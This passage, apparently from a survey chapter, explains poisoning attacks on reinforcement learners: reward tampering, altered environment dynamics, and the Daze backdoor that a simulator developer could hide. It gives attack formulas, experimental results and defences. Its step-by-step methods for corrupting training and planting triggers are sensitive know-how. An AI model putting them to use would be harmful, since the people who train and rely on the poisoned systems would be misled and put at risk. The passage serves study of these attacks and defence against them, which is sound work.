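3. Before each update, it calculates what the table entry would become. It then chooses a reward that places a wanted action just above its rivals, or an unwanted one just below the best wanted action.
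4. When the table favours the target action in that state, the attacker moves on to the next state and preserves what it has already achieved.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid worlds the number of steps this attack needs is only polynomial in the number of states. The proof assumes that Δ is large and that the number of states with a target action grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states.

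On the five-state row, the learner's table disagreed with the target policy on an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000 under the non-adaptive attack and 30.4 under the adaptive one. These figures exaggerate the benefit of reading the table, because Δ was 0.2 for the non-adaptive attacker and 1 for the adaptive one. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used deep RL to optimise attacks under equal limits. At a Δ of 1, the best adaptive attack needed 13 steps, while the larger limit barely helped the non-adaptive ones. At a Δ of 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones.

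Both attackers change the same reward signal and know the environment, so the difference between them comes from being able to read the learner's table. Seeing a learner's progress is therefore valuable in itself, provided the attacker can also make large changes. A victim who cannot fully secure its rewards can still slow an attacker down by keeping value estimates, saved models and training logs private. The attacker may recover some of this information from the learner's behaviour. The black-box attacker that Sun and colleagues describe does this by estimating the victim's policy from its actions.

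### Attacking without prior knowledge

U2, the attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, never reads a learner's internal values. It targets learners that train one after another on the same task, such as autopilots for a fleet of vehicles. The attacker uses the early learners to explore, then imposes its target policy on the rest.

During the first phase, the attacker replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen with equal probability. All actions are then equally good, but a learner cannot know that without trying them. If it neglected one action, it would perform badly in an almost identical environment where that action gave a slightly higher average reward. The learner can distinguish the two environments only by trying the action, so any learner good enough to succeed in both must try it. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and the next states.

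The attacker uses these records to calculate a range of plausible values for each reward and transition probability. It then applies the formula for δ(s, a) with the least favourable values in those ranges, so the penalties are large enough for any plausible environment. It stops exploring when it can guarantee that no penalty exceeds the fully informed attacker's by more than a preset amount. The number of learners it uses in this first phase grows only logarithmically with the length of the series, so their cost, averaged over all the learners, becomes negligible in a long series.

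U2 needs little knowledge, but its attacker must see every state, action and true reward, and be able to overwrite any reward, across many training runs. The seller in the paper's motivating example, who posts fake purchases and reviews to promote a product, has nothing like this access. The coin flips would also be hard to hide, since the early learners would learn nothing about their real task. An attacker who has already watched many other learners train could skip the coin-flip phase. The guarantee covers no-regret learners in environments with finitely many states and actions, so it does not extend to neural networks.

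### Attacks on deep learners

When a neural network controls a simulated robot, the states are continuous, so the attacker cannot list them all or solve for an exact minimum. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses simpler rules. The attacker tries to make the learned policy perform as badly as possible. It sees each state, action and reward as it occurs, but it does not know the learner's algorithm or the environment's dynamics and keeps no history.

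Random corruption is a poor way to achieve this. Subtracting the same amount from rewards at random times penalises all actions equally. At the depot, A would still beat B by 0.5 on average. The paper proposes two alternatives that treat actions differently:

- In the action evasion attack, the attacker picks one action at random for each state and penalises the learner for taking it. In a maze with a single correct route, the learner never gets out if the attacker happens to have picked the right turn at one crossroads.
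- In the action inducing attack, the attacker picks one action at random for each state and penalises all the others. The learner then adopts what is in effect a random policy. This works better in an open maze, where a learner that must avoid one direction can easily find a way round.

The attacker chooses these actions at random, so with only two actions at the depot, it has an even chance of penalising B, which does the learner no harm. In a larger task, it makes so many choices that some will almost certainly do harm.

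The researchers ran the attacks on eight simulated control tasks with six algorithms, including two versions of DQN and PPO. The attacker could alter between 0.5% and 20% of training steps, and its total change to the reward in an episode had to stay below the difference between the best and worst possible episode scores. The researchers judged each attack by the best policy the learner found at any point in training, averaged over 10 runs.

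Random corruption usually had little effect on the learner's performance. The other two attacks, action evasion and action inducing, usually lowered performance substantially, but neither was reliably better. Action evasion was far more harmful to the performance of a simulated running robot trained with one algorithm, while action inducing worked better on a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill. Both failed against one DQN version on a lunar landing task. On the hill-climbing task, the learner rarely chose a penalised action after the first few rounds of training, so the attacker could stay within its budget.

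Sun and colleagues' attack on deep learners can alter only a limited number of training batches, so it has to choose when to act. It simulates the learner's next update to find the batches where a small change would alter the policy most. Because it needs the whole batch before it can choose its changes, it cannot attack a learner that updates after every step. The action evasion and action inducing attacks can target such a learner, and their designers also adapted them to Sun and colleagues' setting, where they reported more damage with less computation.

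Neither of these two attacks can impose a chosen target policy. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) present what they describe as the first black-box attack that can impose one on deep learners. They report steering several state-of-the-art algorithms towards various target policies on limited budgets.

### When rewards must stay within a range

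Many of these attacks assume that the attacker can make a reward as low as it likes. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed reward range, here 0 to 1, makes some target policies harder to impose. The attacker sits between the learner and the environment. It can change the reward, the learner's action, or both, but only when the learner departs from the target policy.

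Altering rewards alone is not always enough. Suppose each trip from the depot lasts two steps. Action B gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to a yard, where the target policy's next action gives 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Action A leads to a harbour, where the target policy's next action gives 1. The attacker can cut A's own reward no lower than 0, so the trip through the harbour still gives a total of 1 and the learner will choose A. If rewards could be negative, the attacker could record a reward of −1 for A and succeed.

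Replacing actions alone can fail too, as it does in the original one-state depot. When the learner chooses A, the attacker can carry out B instead, and the learner records a reward of 0.5 for A. But this only makes A look as good as B, so the learner has no reason to prefer B.

An attacker who can change both the learner's actions and its rewards can impose any target policy without knowing anything about the environment. Whenever the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and records a reward of 0. Every choice then has the same effect on the environment, but only the target action can earn a reward, so it is the best choice at each step and over the whole episode. If the learner's total regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T, the total amount of interference also grows roughly as √T, so training for a hundred times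 as long would require only about ten times as much interference.

The two impossibility results depend on the rule that the attacker does not change the rewards for target actions, which keeps the total amount of tampering low. Without that rule, the attacker could set the reward to 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action, which would make any target policy optimal. A limited reward range therefore does not stop an attacker that is willing to interfere throughout training. However, the attacker must keep interfering after the learner has adopted the target policy, which gives the victim more opportunities to notice.

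### Which tasks an attacker can poison cheaply

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for which tasks an attacker can poison efficiently. An attack is efficient if the learner follows the target policy in nearly all episodes and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

The test applies to linear MDPs, in which a list of numbers called features describes each combination of state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the transition probabilities depend on them linearly as well. The attacker looks for new reward weights that give the largest possible gap ε\* under three conditions:

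- in every state the target policy visits, the target action is worth at least ε\* more than any other action;
- the rewards for target actions in those states do not change;
- the weights stay below a size limit.

This is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. If ε\* is positive, the attacker can poison the task with little tampering. Otherwise, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the task intrinsically robust. They prove that attacking an algorithm with no special defences can then require an amount of tampering that grows in proportion to the length of training.

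A learner can be robust because its actions share features. Suppose a learner at the depot makes a single choice and predicts the reward as a weight times the length of the journey. Journey A has length 1, journey B has length 0.5, and the true weight is 1. The attacker must leave B's reward at 0.5, which fixes the weight at 1 and therefore A's predicted reward at 1, so the gap ε\* is −0.5. Recording a 0 every time the learner tries A does not help the attacker for long, because the genuine records of B raise the weight again. A learner that stored a separate value for each action would not have this protection, since the attacker could lower A's value without affecting B's.

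The attacker in this test has slightly more freedom than the one Rangi and colleagues study, because it may change any reward in states the target policy never visits. In the harbour example, it could set all the harbour's rewards to 0, which would take little total change to the rewards because the learner would soon stop going there. But if one B journey in ten also ended at the harbour, the attacker could not change the target action's reward there. If rewards had to stay between 0 and 1, B would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.69, and A would still be worth at least 1.

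To try the test on realistic tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to produce approximately linear descriptions of three control problems. The training is partly random, so the same problem yielded some descriptions that the test classed as vulnerable and others as robust. They collected 100 of each and attacked the learners for up to 20,000 episodes. The percentages below show how often the learner's policy matched the test's prediction.

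| Task | Attacker's target | Attack succeeded when the test predicted vulnerability | Attack failed when the test predicted robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum sideways | 97% | 93% |

The test's predictions are accurate, but a victim should be careful about relying on a favourable one, because the attack still reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the cases that the test had classed as robust. The result also applies to the learned description of the task and not to the underlying task, for which the researchers say there may be no guarantee. A company that retrained its system could therefore make a robust learner vulnerable without changing the task.

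### Who can write to a reward channel

Whether any of these attacks is realistic depends on where the reward comes from.

If the victim's own program calculates the reward, an outsider who can alter the reward can probably edit the buffer too, and has little reason to change only the rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give training on an untrusted simulator as a practical example of reward tampering. This example is plausible only if the simulator also returns the reward, which MuJoCo and PyBullet do not.

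If a reward comes from a sensor, anyone who can tamper with the sensor or its connection can alter the reward. Rangi and colleagues suggest that poachers might falsify the feedback to a system that coordinates drones over a conservation area. To carry out the researchers' combined attack, the poachers would also have to see the actions the system chose and change what the drones do.

People can change a system's rewards without breaking into it if the system learns from their behaviour. Recommendation systems use clicks, purchases and viewing time as rewards, and a chatbot might use the tone of a user's reply. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who answers a friendly greeting angrily so that the chatbot learns to avoid it. They also mention Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. They do not say that Tay learned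 from rewards, but it shows that people will try to corrupt a learning system through ordinary use.

Users have much less power than the attackers in these papers. Each user controls only the rewards from their own interactions and cannot see the learner's value estimates. A large group of fake accounts might supply the 0.5% to 20% of rewards that the attacks on deep learners require. The group would also have to recognise the learner's state and apply the same rule consistently, which is easier for one program on the reward channel than for many accounts. The same limits apply to users who rate a language model's answers.

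### Defences against corrupted rewards

Zhang and colleagues' thresholds suggest designing rewards so that the best action in each state is far better than the alternatives. This helps only if something else limits the size of the attacker's changes. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the gaps ten times larger, but an attacker who can also make changes ten times larger is no worse off.

Some learning algorithms have guarantees against corrupted data. Rangi and colleagues discuss one, BARBAR-RL, whose average regret shrinks to zero if total corruption grows more slowly than √T. Their own attack requires total corruption of about √T, which is close to the least that could defeat every algorithm of this kind. These guarantees do not cover deep RL. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a robust algorithm whose designers tested it on deep learners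 only against a reward-flipping attack. The paper found that attack to be weak and warns that testing against weak attacks can give a false sense of security.

Another approach is to train a model on corrupted rewards so that it learns to perform well despite them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) applies this to in-context learners. These are transformer networks that learn a new task by reading a record of their recent states, actions and rewards, while their weights stay fixed. Corrupted rewards in the record still change what the network learns about the task, so the effect resembles ordinary poisoning.

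AT-DPT starts from an existing model, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). It trains an attacker for each of 200 practice tasks to reduce the model's true reward, while training the model to name the best action from the corrupted record. In the main test, the learner chooses 500 times between five options with unknown average payoffs between 0 and 1, and the attacker can alter 40% of the rewards. The table gives the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option, so lower is better. The comparison includes two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, and versions of both that other researchers designed to resist corruption.

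| Algorithm | Attacker trained against it | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| Robust UCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

AT-DPT loses far less performance to a purposeful attacker than the other algorithms do, and it performs about as well against attackers trained on those algorithms. The existing robust algorithms provide little protection at this level of corruption. But AT-DPT has no advantage when the corruption is random.

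The protection also depends on the kind of attacker the model was trained against. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested AT-DPT against an adaptive attacker, which bases its changes on the learner's past choices. A model trained only against non-adaptive attackers lost 88.1, about as much as the undefended algorithms. One trained against adaptive attackers lost 37.1, but its loss with no attack rose from 13.8 to 21.3. On a small grid with two goals, AT-DPT earned about 13% less than plain DPT when there was no attack. Under attack, it did only slightly better than a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

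AT-DPT also needs a reliable source of best actions. When the researchers replaced 30% of the best actions with second-best ones, the loss under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. The method also needs practice environments that nobody outside the training team has tampered with, so the victim still has to secure its rewards while it trains the model.

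## Attacks on how the environment responds to actions

An attacker who can change neither the stored experience nor the rewards may still control where actions lead. Usually, the attacker makes each unwanted action lead to a worse state. The learner's records and rewards are then genuine, but they come from an environment where the attacker's preferred action really is the best one. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering a simulator's dynamics, but the attacks below impose a target policy.

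### A dead end at the depot

Suppose the attacker rebuilds the depot. Action A still gives a reward of 1, but with probability p it now leads to a dead end, where the learner stays forever and receives no reward. Action B still gives 0.5 and leads back to the depot.

Always choosing B is worth 5. Choosing A once and B from then on is worth

1 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × 5 = 5.5 − 4.5p,

which is less than 5 when p is greater than 1/9. Always choosing A is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.9p), which drops below 5 at the same point. Once p exceeds 1/9, B is therefore optimal, although the attacker has not touched a single reward.

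Now suppose that B gives a reward of 0. Always choosing B is worth nothing, while A is worth at least 1 even if it leads to the dead end every time, so no value of p makes B the better choice. The dead end deters a learner only by cutting off later rewards, and a learner that always chooses B has none to lose. If B instead gives a reward of b, always choosing it is worth 10b, so the attacker can succeed only if b is above 0.1. An attacker who could write rewards of any size would not face this limit.

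### Finding the smallest change to the dynamics

Rakhsha and colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem. A policy π scores its average reward per step, Σ μ(s)R(s, π(s)), where μ(s) is the share of time the learner spends in state s. The attacker looks for the transition probabilities closest to the original ones that meet three conditions:

- the shares of time μ must be the ones that the new probabilities produce;
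- the target policy must outscore every neighbouring policy by at least ε, where a neighbour differs from the target in only one state;
- every transition must keep at least a fraction δ of its original probability.

Comparing the target with its neighbours is enough, because a policy that beats all its neighbours by ε also beats every other policy by ε. With 100 states and two actions, this reduces the comparisons from 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 to 100. The third condition keeps every state reachable from every other, which rules out a permanent dead end like the one at the depot. But δ can be tiny, so an action may still almost always lead to a bad state.

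The reward version of this problem is convex and always has a solution. Changing rewards does not affect where the learner goes, so the attacker can calculate every μ in advance, and the conditions on the rewards are linear. Changing the dynamics changes μ as well. The new shares must satisfy

μ(s) = Σ P(s′, π(s′), s) · μ(s′),

which multiplies two unknowns together. The problem is then no longer convex in general, and standard methods may not find the best solution.

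The attack problem is much easier to solve if the attacker changes only where the non-target actions lead. The value of each state under the target policy then stays fixed, and the attacker can solve a separate small convex problem for each unwanted action. To approximate a solution to the harder problem, in which the effects of target actions can also change, Rakhsha and colleagues generate several altered environments where the target policy earns more reward than before, then solve the easier problem starting from each.

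Some tasks have no solution at all. If all rewards are within ε of one another, all policies have average rewards within ε of one another too, so no change to the dynamics can create the required margin. Rakhsha and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a solution. They take the state with the lowest value under the target policy and treat it as a sink, shifting probability from each unwanted action towards it. Ignoring the margin, the share of probability to shift is

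(what the learner gains from the unwanted action) ÷ (what it would lose if that action led to the sink).

At the depot, this gives 0.5/4.5, or 1/9 again. The guarantee applies if a nearly complete shift would leave the target action ahead by ε(1 + D), where D is the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy. An attacker who doesn't meet this condition might still succeed by making the target actions lead to better states.

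In the extended version, Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change rewards and dynamics together and calculate which requires less change. Each unit of probability moved from a good state to a bad one lowers an action's value by γ times the difference between the two states' values. Changing the dynamics therefore works best when some states are much better than others. At the depot, the attacker has to move 1/9 of A's probability. Counting both the decrease in one transition and the increase in the other, the total change is about 0.22, compared with 0.5 for the same attack through rewards. This comparison gives a unit of each kind of change equal weight. In practice, the relative weight depends on which of the two the attacker can reach.

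### Tests on planners and learners

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attacks on a row of four states with two actions, left and right. Each action works as intended 90% of the time and otherwise sends the learner to a random state. The researchers varied the first state's reward between −5 and 5, and set the reward to 0.5 in the two middle states and −0.5 in the last. The target policy is to move right in every state.

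The first victim was a planner, which receives the altered environment and calculates the best policy. Attacks on the rewards always succeeded, but they needed larger changes as the required margin grew. Attacks on the dynamics became impossible once the margin exceeded 0.85. Attackers who could also change the outcomes of target actions often needed much smaller changes, but took longer to find them.

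| What the attacker changes | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, any action | 0.011 | 0.83 |
| Rewards, unwanted actions only | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| Dynamics, any action | 3.3 | 157 |
| Dynamics, unwanted actions only | 0.034 | 1.17 |

The second victim, a no-regret algorithm called UCRL, had to learn by acting. As in the reward attacks, when the attacker left the target actions alone, its average cost per step shrank towards zero. When it altered them as well, its total cost grew in proportion to the length of training.

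Because the altered dynamics stay the same throughout training, a simulator's developer who knew all the original rewards and transition probabilities could install the changes once and never observe the learner. Rakhsha and colleagues' results show that an attacker who can change only the dynamics cannot teach some target policies. Their conclusion that an attacker can easily teach any target policy "under mild conditions" is therefore a fair description of the reward attack but not of the dynamics attack.

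### Adjusting the environment as the victim learns

The attacker in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* does not choose one altered environment in advance. Xu and colleagues make the attacker a reinforcement learner too, working above the victim and on a slower clock. Its actions are adjustments to environment settings, such as the height of the ground. One round of the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker looks at the victim's current policy and at the adjustments made so far.
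2. It chooses a new adjustment, which changes the dynamics.
3. The victim trains in the altered environment for a fixed number of steps.
4. The attacker calculates a cost from the victim's new policy and the altered dynamics, and uses it to improve its own strategy.

The cost compares what now happens with what the attacker would ideally like, which is a victim that follows the target policy in an unaltered environment. Let T and π be the current dynamics and policy, and T₀ and π\* the original dynamics and target policy. For each state and action, the attacker averages the following quantity over the next states s′ and next actions a′ that the current process produces:

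log [T(s′|s, a) · π(a′|s′)] − log [T₀(s′|s, a) · π\*(a′|s′)].

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. The logarithms separate into a part for the dynamics and a part for the policy, so the measure combines a penalty for altering the environment with a penalty for failing to change the victim. The attacker then weights each state and action by how often the victim encounters it. Changes in states the victim never visits therefore add nothing to the penalty, even though a person inspecting the environment might notice them.

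Xu and colleagues tested the attack on a grid that represents hilly ground. The chance that a move succeeds depends on the difference in height between neighbouring cells, and every step reduces the victim's reward by 1. The attacker wanted the victim to take a different path to its destination. By the end of training, the victim chose the action the attacker wanted in 95% of the targeted states. The researchers also tested two versions of the adaptive reward attack by Zhang and colleagues, which reached 85% and 40%. They then used a flat grid with two goals, where a normal learner goes to the first. The attacker redirected the victim to the second goal and reached 94%.

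These results do not show that controlling the environment is more powerful than controlling the rewards, because the two attackers' budgets are not comparable and the environment attacker also knew the exact dynamics. Its changes were not always small, either. In the two-goal grid, it raised one action's probability of leaving the victim standing still by 0.793.

### Attacking a learner the attacker has not seen before

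Altering the environment can work against several kinds of learner because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm mainly determines how quickly the learner finds it. Xu and colleagues tested this on Q-learning and Sarsa, which update their estimates after every step, and on Monte Carlo learning, which waits until the end of an episode. An attacker that had practised on a copy of the victim reached nearly 100% success against all three within 2,000 steps. When the attacker practised on one algorithm and attacked another, it still exceeded 80% within 3,000 steps. Practising on Q-learning gave the best results and practising on Monte Carlo the worst, which the researchers attribute partly to how much the practice learner explores.

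In these tests, the attacker could still read the victim's policy. Xu and colleagues then removed that access too, leaving the attacker with only the victim's sequence of states and actions. A neural network compressed each sequence into a short list of numbers from which a second network could predict the victim's choices. The attacker used this list in place of the policy. It eventually did as well as it had with the policy, but took longer, partly because it first had to collect enough observations.

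*Spiking Pitch Black*, the 2022 follow-up, removes the attacker's need for a complete model of the environment. Xu and colleagues add a network that learns to predict the next state, so the compressed description covers the environment's dynamics as well as the victim's behaviour. The attacker compares this description with one made from examples of the behaviour it wants. Because the description reflects only the parts of the environment the victim has experienced, the attacker adds a separate penalty for the total change in the settings.

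On the hilly grid, this attacker performed about as well as the one with full knowledge but took about 20% longer to train. Without the penalty, the altered heights differed from the natural ones by 54% on the paper's measure by the time the attack had fully succeeded. A strong penalty reduced the difference to 40%, which is still a large change to the terrain. The attacker then needed 800 practice episodes to learn its strategy, compared with 300 under a weak penalty.

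Xu and colleagues also attacked deep learners in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The attacker controlled the wind's strength and direction and aimed to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps. It adjusted the wind once every 80 training episodes. A victim using DQN adopted the behaviour within two adjustments, and one using PPO within three. Strategies learned against either algorithm also worked on the other, and on an older policy-gradient method within ten adjustments. The poisoned agents kept hovering after the researchers restored the natural environment. The researchers judged success by whether the victim's flight reached 90% similarity to the desired one in the attacker's own compressed description, which is weaker evidence than a count of flights that ended in hovering.

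### The 2024 attack rewrites the record

*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* also assumes an attacker who does not know the dynamics, but this attacker intercepts each batch of experience between the environment and the learner. The attacker changes the recorded rewards and next states, leaving the real dynamics as they were. This is therefore an attack on rewards and recorded experience. The maker of a simulator that returns only states could not carry it out in full, because it also requires changing rewards.

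The attacker fakes the dynamics by sometimes replacing the recorded next state with one chosen at random from the states the action could really have led to. Each state-action pair has its own probability of replacement. The attacker adjusts these probabilities and the false rewards together, using each new batch to estimate which small changes would bring the target policy closer to being optimal.

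An attacker that substitutes only reachable states produces more believable false records but has fewer options. At the original depot, both actions can lead only back to the depot. The attacker has no other state to substitute, so it could change only the rewards.

The researchers tested the attack in a maze where a normal Q-learning agent would start by moving right. The attacker wanted it to move down, through squares with a penalty of 5. Averaged over five repetitions, the agent's learned value for moving down from the starting square was 1 higher than for any other move, which was the margin the attacker had set. The attacker did this by raising the reward for moving down and lowering the reward for moving right. When changes to the next states were penalized more heavily, the attacker changed the rewards more.

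This evidence is limited because the learner received a sample of every action in every state at each round, so it never had to explore. The researchers also did not prove that the method converges, leaving that to future work. If the attacker falsifies only the next state, a victim whose records come from consecutive steps could easily detect this, because the false state will not match the state in which the following step begins.

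### Are rewards really harder to reach than the environment?

Xu and colleagues justify environment attacks by arguing that rewards are often internal to the learner, so an outsider can't alter them but can alter the surroundings. Their examples are a robot whose rewards come from embedded sensors and a man whose reward for preparing breakfast depends on how hungry he is. In the 2022 paper, Xu and colleagues add that third parties can easily access the settings of an environment. Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, gives road friction, air resistance and the slope of a mountain as examples.

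The claim about rewards holds when the victim calculates them itself, as users of MuJoCo and PyBullet do, but not when the environment returns a reward with each new state. LunarLander, part of a public collection of training environments called OpenAI Gym, returns rewards this way, so anyone who could change its wind could normally change its rewards too. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can do by changing only the wind, but not that such an attacker would lack access to the reward. The claim also fails for systems that take their rewards from clicks or ratings, since outsiders supply those directly.

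The claim about the environment is weaker. Someone could wet a road or put an obstacle on it, but could hardly set the wind to a chosen strength at regular intervals, or reshape 40% of a landscape, while a robot trained there. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* similarly objects that the 2022 attack comes with no workable way to alter the settings. (It also incorrectly describes that attack as changing the rewards.) In a simulator, such settings are numbers in a program, so the developer or someone who can edit the victim's files can easily change them. Someone who can edit those files has access to the victim's machine and may also be able to change the rewards or the buffer.

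Rakhsha and colleagues give two examples where outsiders have more natural influence over the dynamics. In inventory management, supply and demand determine how stock levels change, so a large customer could affect the dynamics by changing its orders. For a conversational agent, the state is the conversation so far, and the other speaker helps determine the next state. Neither the customer nor the speaker can set the transition probabilities freely, as the attacker in the theory can.

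Both adaptive attacks also require the attacker to observe the victim's states and actions during training. A simulator has this information because it receives the actions and produces the states. To use it, the developer would still have to build the attack strategy into the simulator or have the simulator send data back. Someone tampering with a real road might be able to film the vehicle but would not see its exact sensor readings or motor commands.

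The attacker also needs a practice learner, which is a less obvious requirement. It develops its strategy by repeatedly training this substitute on the victim's task, and the substitute can't learn that task without suitable rewards. The attacker does not have to write the victim's rewards, but it must either know them well enough to imitate them or have a working copy of the whole training set-up. In LunarLander, Xu and colleagues also had to train an agent to hover, using modified rewards, to give the attacker examples of the behaviour it wanted. If a robot's rewards were as private as the breakfast example suggests, the attacker would struggle to train either agent.

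These attacks are therefore most realistic when the attacker develops a widely used simulator, particularly if its users train on standard tasks with published rewards. The developer can practise in private, change any setting and watch every action. An outsider who can alter only the physical surroundings lacks most of these advantages.

### How a victim can respond

When an attack really changes the dynamics, the buffer accurately records what happened, so the victim has to check the environment instead. It can compare the environment's settings with those of a trusted copy, or take the same actions in both and compare how often each result occurs. This is easiest for a simulator whose correct behaviour the victim already knows. At the depot, a dead end that follows A one time in nine would show up after a few dozen trials.

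Testing the finished policy is also more useful here than against a backdoor, as long as the attacker doesn't control the test environment. A tester would easily notice a spacecraft that hovers without landing, but might pass a robot that takes a slightly longer path to its destination.

Xu and colleagues assume that the victim keeps training normally however much its environment changes. They acknowledge that some RL methods can detect and adapt to shifts in settings such as friction, although their designers mostly did not have a deliberate attacker in mind.

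Xu proposes a way to repair a policy after the attack. Several RL systems first pool what they have learned about how their environments work. A poisoned agent uses this shared knowledge to quickly identify the dynamics of its real environment, then retrains on experience generated by its model of those dynamics. Xu reports that this restored performance after both the 2021 and 2022 attacks, in tests that included balancing a pole on a cart. Because an attacker may also have poisoned some of the systems that contribute knowledge, Xu varied the proportion of poisoned systems in the tests. A victim with its own trustworthy simulator could retrain there instead, without relying on other systems.

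## Backdoors planted by a simulator that cannot see rewards

To push a victim towards a target policy, a simulator's developer has to know the victim's rewards well enough to imitate them. Planting a backdoor takes less knowledge. *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, by Rathbun and colleagues, presents Daze, an attack that works without reading or changing rewards. It relies on the fact that random actions perform badly in almost any task worth training for. If the learner sees the trigger and does not take the target action, the simulator ignores the learner's choices for a few steps and carries out random actions instead.

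### What the developer controls

The attacker writes a simulator, builds the attack into it and publishes it, and has no further contact with the training after that. The simulator has to be accurate enough for policies trained in it to work on real robots, since otherwise nobody would use it. Like MuJoCo and PyBullet, it returns states but no rewards. Rathbun and colleagues also mention cloud computing companies as possible attackers, but a company that hosts the whole training run could edit the buffer directly.

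The developer therefore cannot use TrojDRL, SleeperNets or Q-Incept, which all need access to rewards. It also doesn't know what its users will train for. The same code has to work for users who might be teaching a robot to cross a road junction or to carry a tray.

The developer can do two things: add a mark to the states the simulator returns, such as a few altered pixels in a camera image, and carry out a different action from the one the learner sent. Gravity, friction and lighting stay the same, which is why Rathbun and colleagues write that Daze leaves the simulator's underlying dynamics unmodified. But the dynamics do change for the learner, because its action no longer determines what happens next. Daze is both an inner-loop attack and an environment-only attack.

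### The three modes

The attack is a short piece of code wrapped around an ordinary simulator. It runs each time the learner sends an action, in one of three modes:

1. **Normal.** The simulator carries out the learner's action. With a small probability β, the poisoning rate, it adds the trigger to the state it returns and switches to triggered mode.
2. **Triggered.** The simulator compares the learner's next action with the target action. If they match closely enough, it carries out nothing, returns the same state without the trigger, and goes back to normal. Otherwise it switches to dazed mode.
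3. **Dazed.** The simulator discards the learner's actions and carries out random ones for a set number of steps. It adds a different mark, such as visual noise, to the states it returns, and removes it when the learner regains control.

The number of random steps is a constant k multiplied by the learner's error. When actions are discrete, the error is either 0 or 1, so any wrong action leads to k random steps. For continuous actions, such as motor speeds, the error is the largest difference between any part of the chosen action and the same part of the target. A smaller error therefore brings a shorter punishment, so the learner can approach the target gradually.

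The pause in triggered mode, which Rathbun and colleagues call a "null transition", hides the danger of the target action from the learner. Suppose the target action is to accelerate into a junction. When the learner chooses to accelerate in response to the trigger, the simulator accepts the command but does not carry it out, so no crash enters the buffer, whereas the motors on a real robot will carry it out.

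### Daze at the depot

Suppose again that the developer wants the learner to choose B when a mark appears on the depot door, and that the victim's reward code scores the action actually carried out. A random choice between A and B earns 0.75 on average, which is 0.25 less than A. Ignoring the trigger and losing control for n steps therefore costs

0.25 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1,

or about 1.42 when n is 8. In the idealised version of the attack, choosing B at the marked depot costs nothing, because the simulator carries out whatever the learner would have done without the mark, which is A. B is then worth 10 and A about 8.58.

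Lowering B's reward strengthens this attack. If B's reward were 0 instead of 0.5, the eight random steps would reduce the learner's return by about 2.85, while choosing B at the marked depot would still not reduce it. The dead-end attack, by contrast, was impossible when B's reward was 0.

A real simulator can't query the learner for the action it would have taken without the mark. It can only return the unmarked state and wait for another action, which uses up a step. If the reward code gives 0 for a step on which nothing happens, B at the marked depot is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. That still beats the 8.58 for ignoring the trigger, but by much less. With only four random steps, ignoring the trigger would be worth 9.14 and the learner would keep choosing A, so the punishment has to last at least five steps here.

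Rathbun and colleagues found that the length of the punishment also matters in practice. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack succeeded 25% to 40% of the time with k at 1 and 86% to 94% of the time with k at 8. Showing the trigger more often could make the attack less effective. With k at 16, raising the poisoning rate from 0.25% to 2% lowered the success rate from 95% to 86% and cut the robot's normal return by about a third.

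The attack also depends on how the victim calculates rewards. If the depot's reward code scored the action the learner sent, regardless of what the simulator then did, losing control would not lower the learner's reward and the attack would fail. But in most robot tasks, rewards depend at least partly on where the robot ends up, and random actions take it to worse places.

### Why the attack should work on almost any task

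Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about the idealised version. They assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, so that any policy which does no better than random choice in some state has a better alternative. Under this assumption:

- a policy that is optimal in the altered environment always takes the target action when it sees the trigger;
- the same policy is also optimal on the victim's original task.

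The proof compares Daze with a harmless environment that shows the same marks but leaves the learner in control during the dazed steps. Because the marks don't affect the task there, the best possible return is the same as on the original task. A learner that ignores the target action under Daze earns what it would earn in the harmless environment by choosing at random for several steps, which is by assumption less than the best possible return. A learner that always takes the target action loses nothing, so every optimal policy takes it. An optimal policy therefore never enters dazed mode and faces the original task with an occasional meaningless mark.

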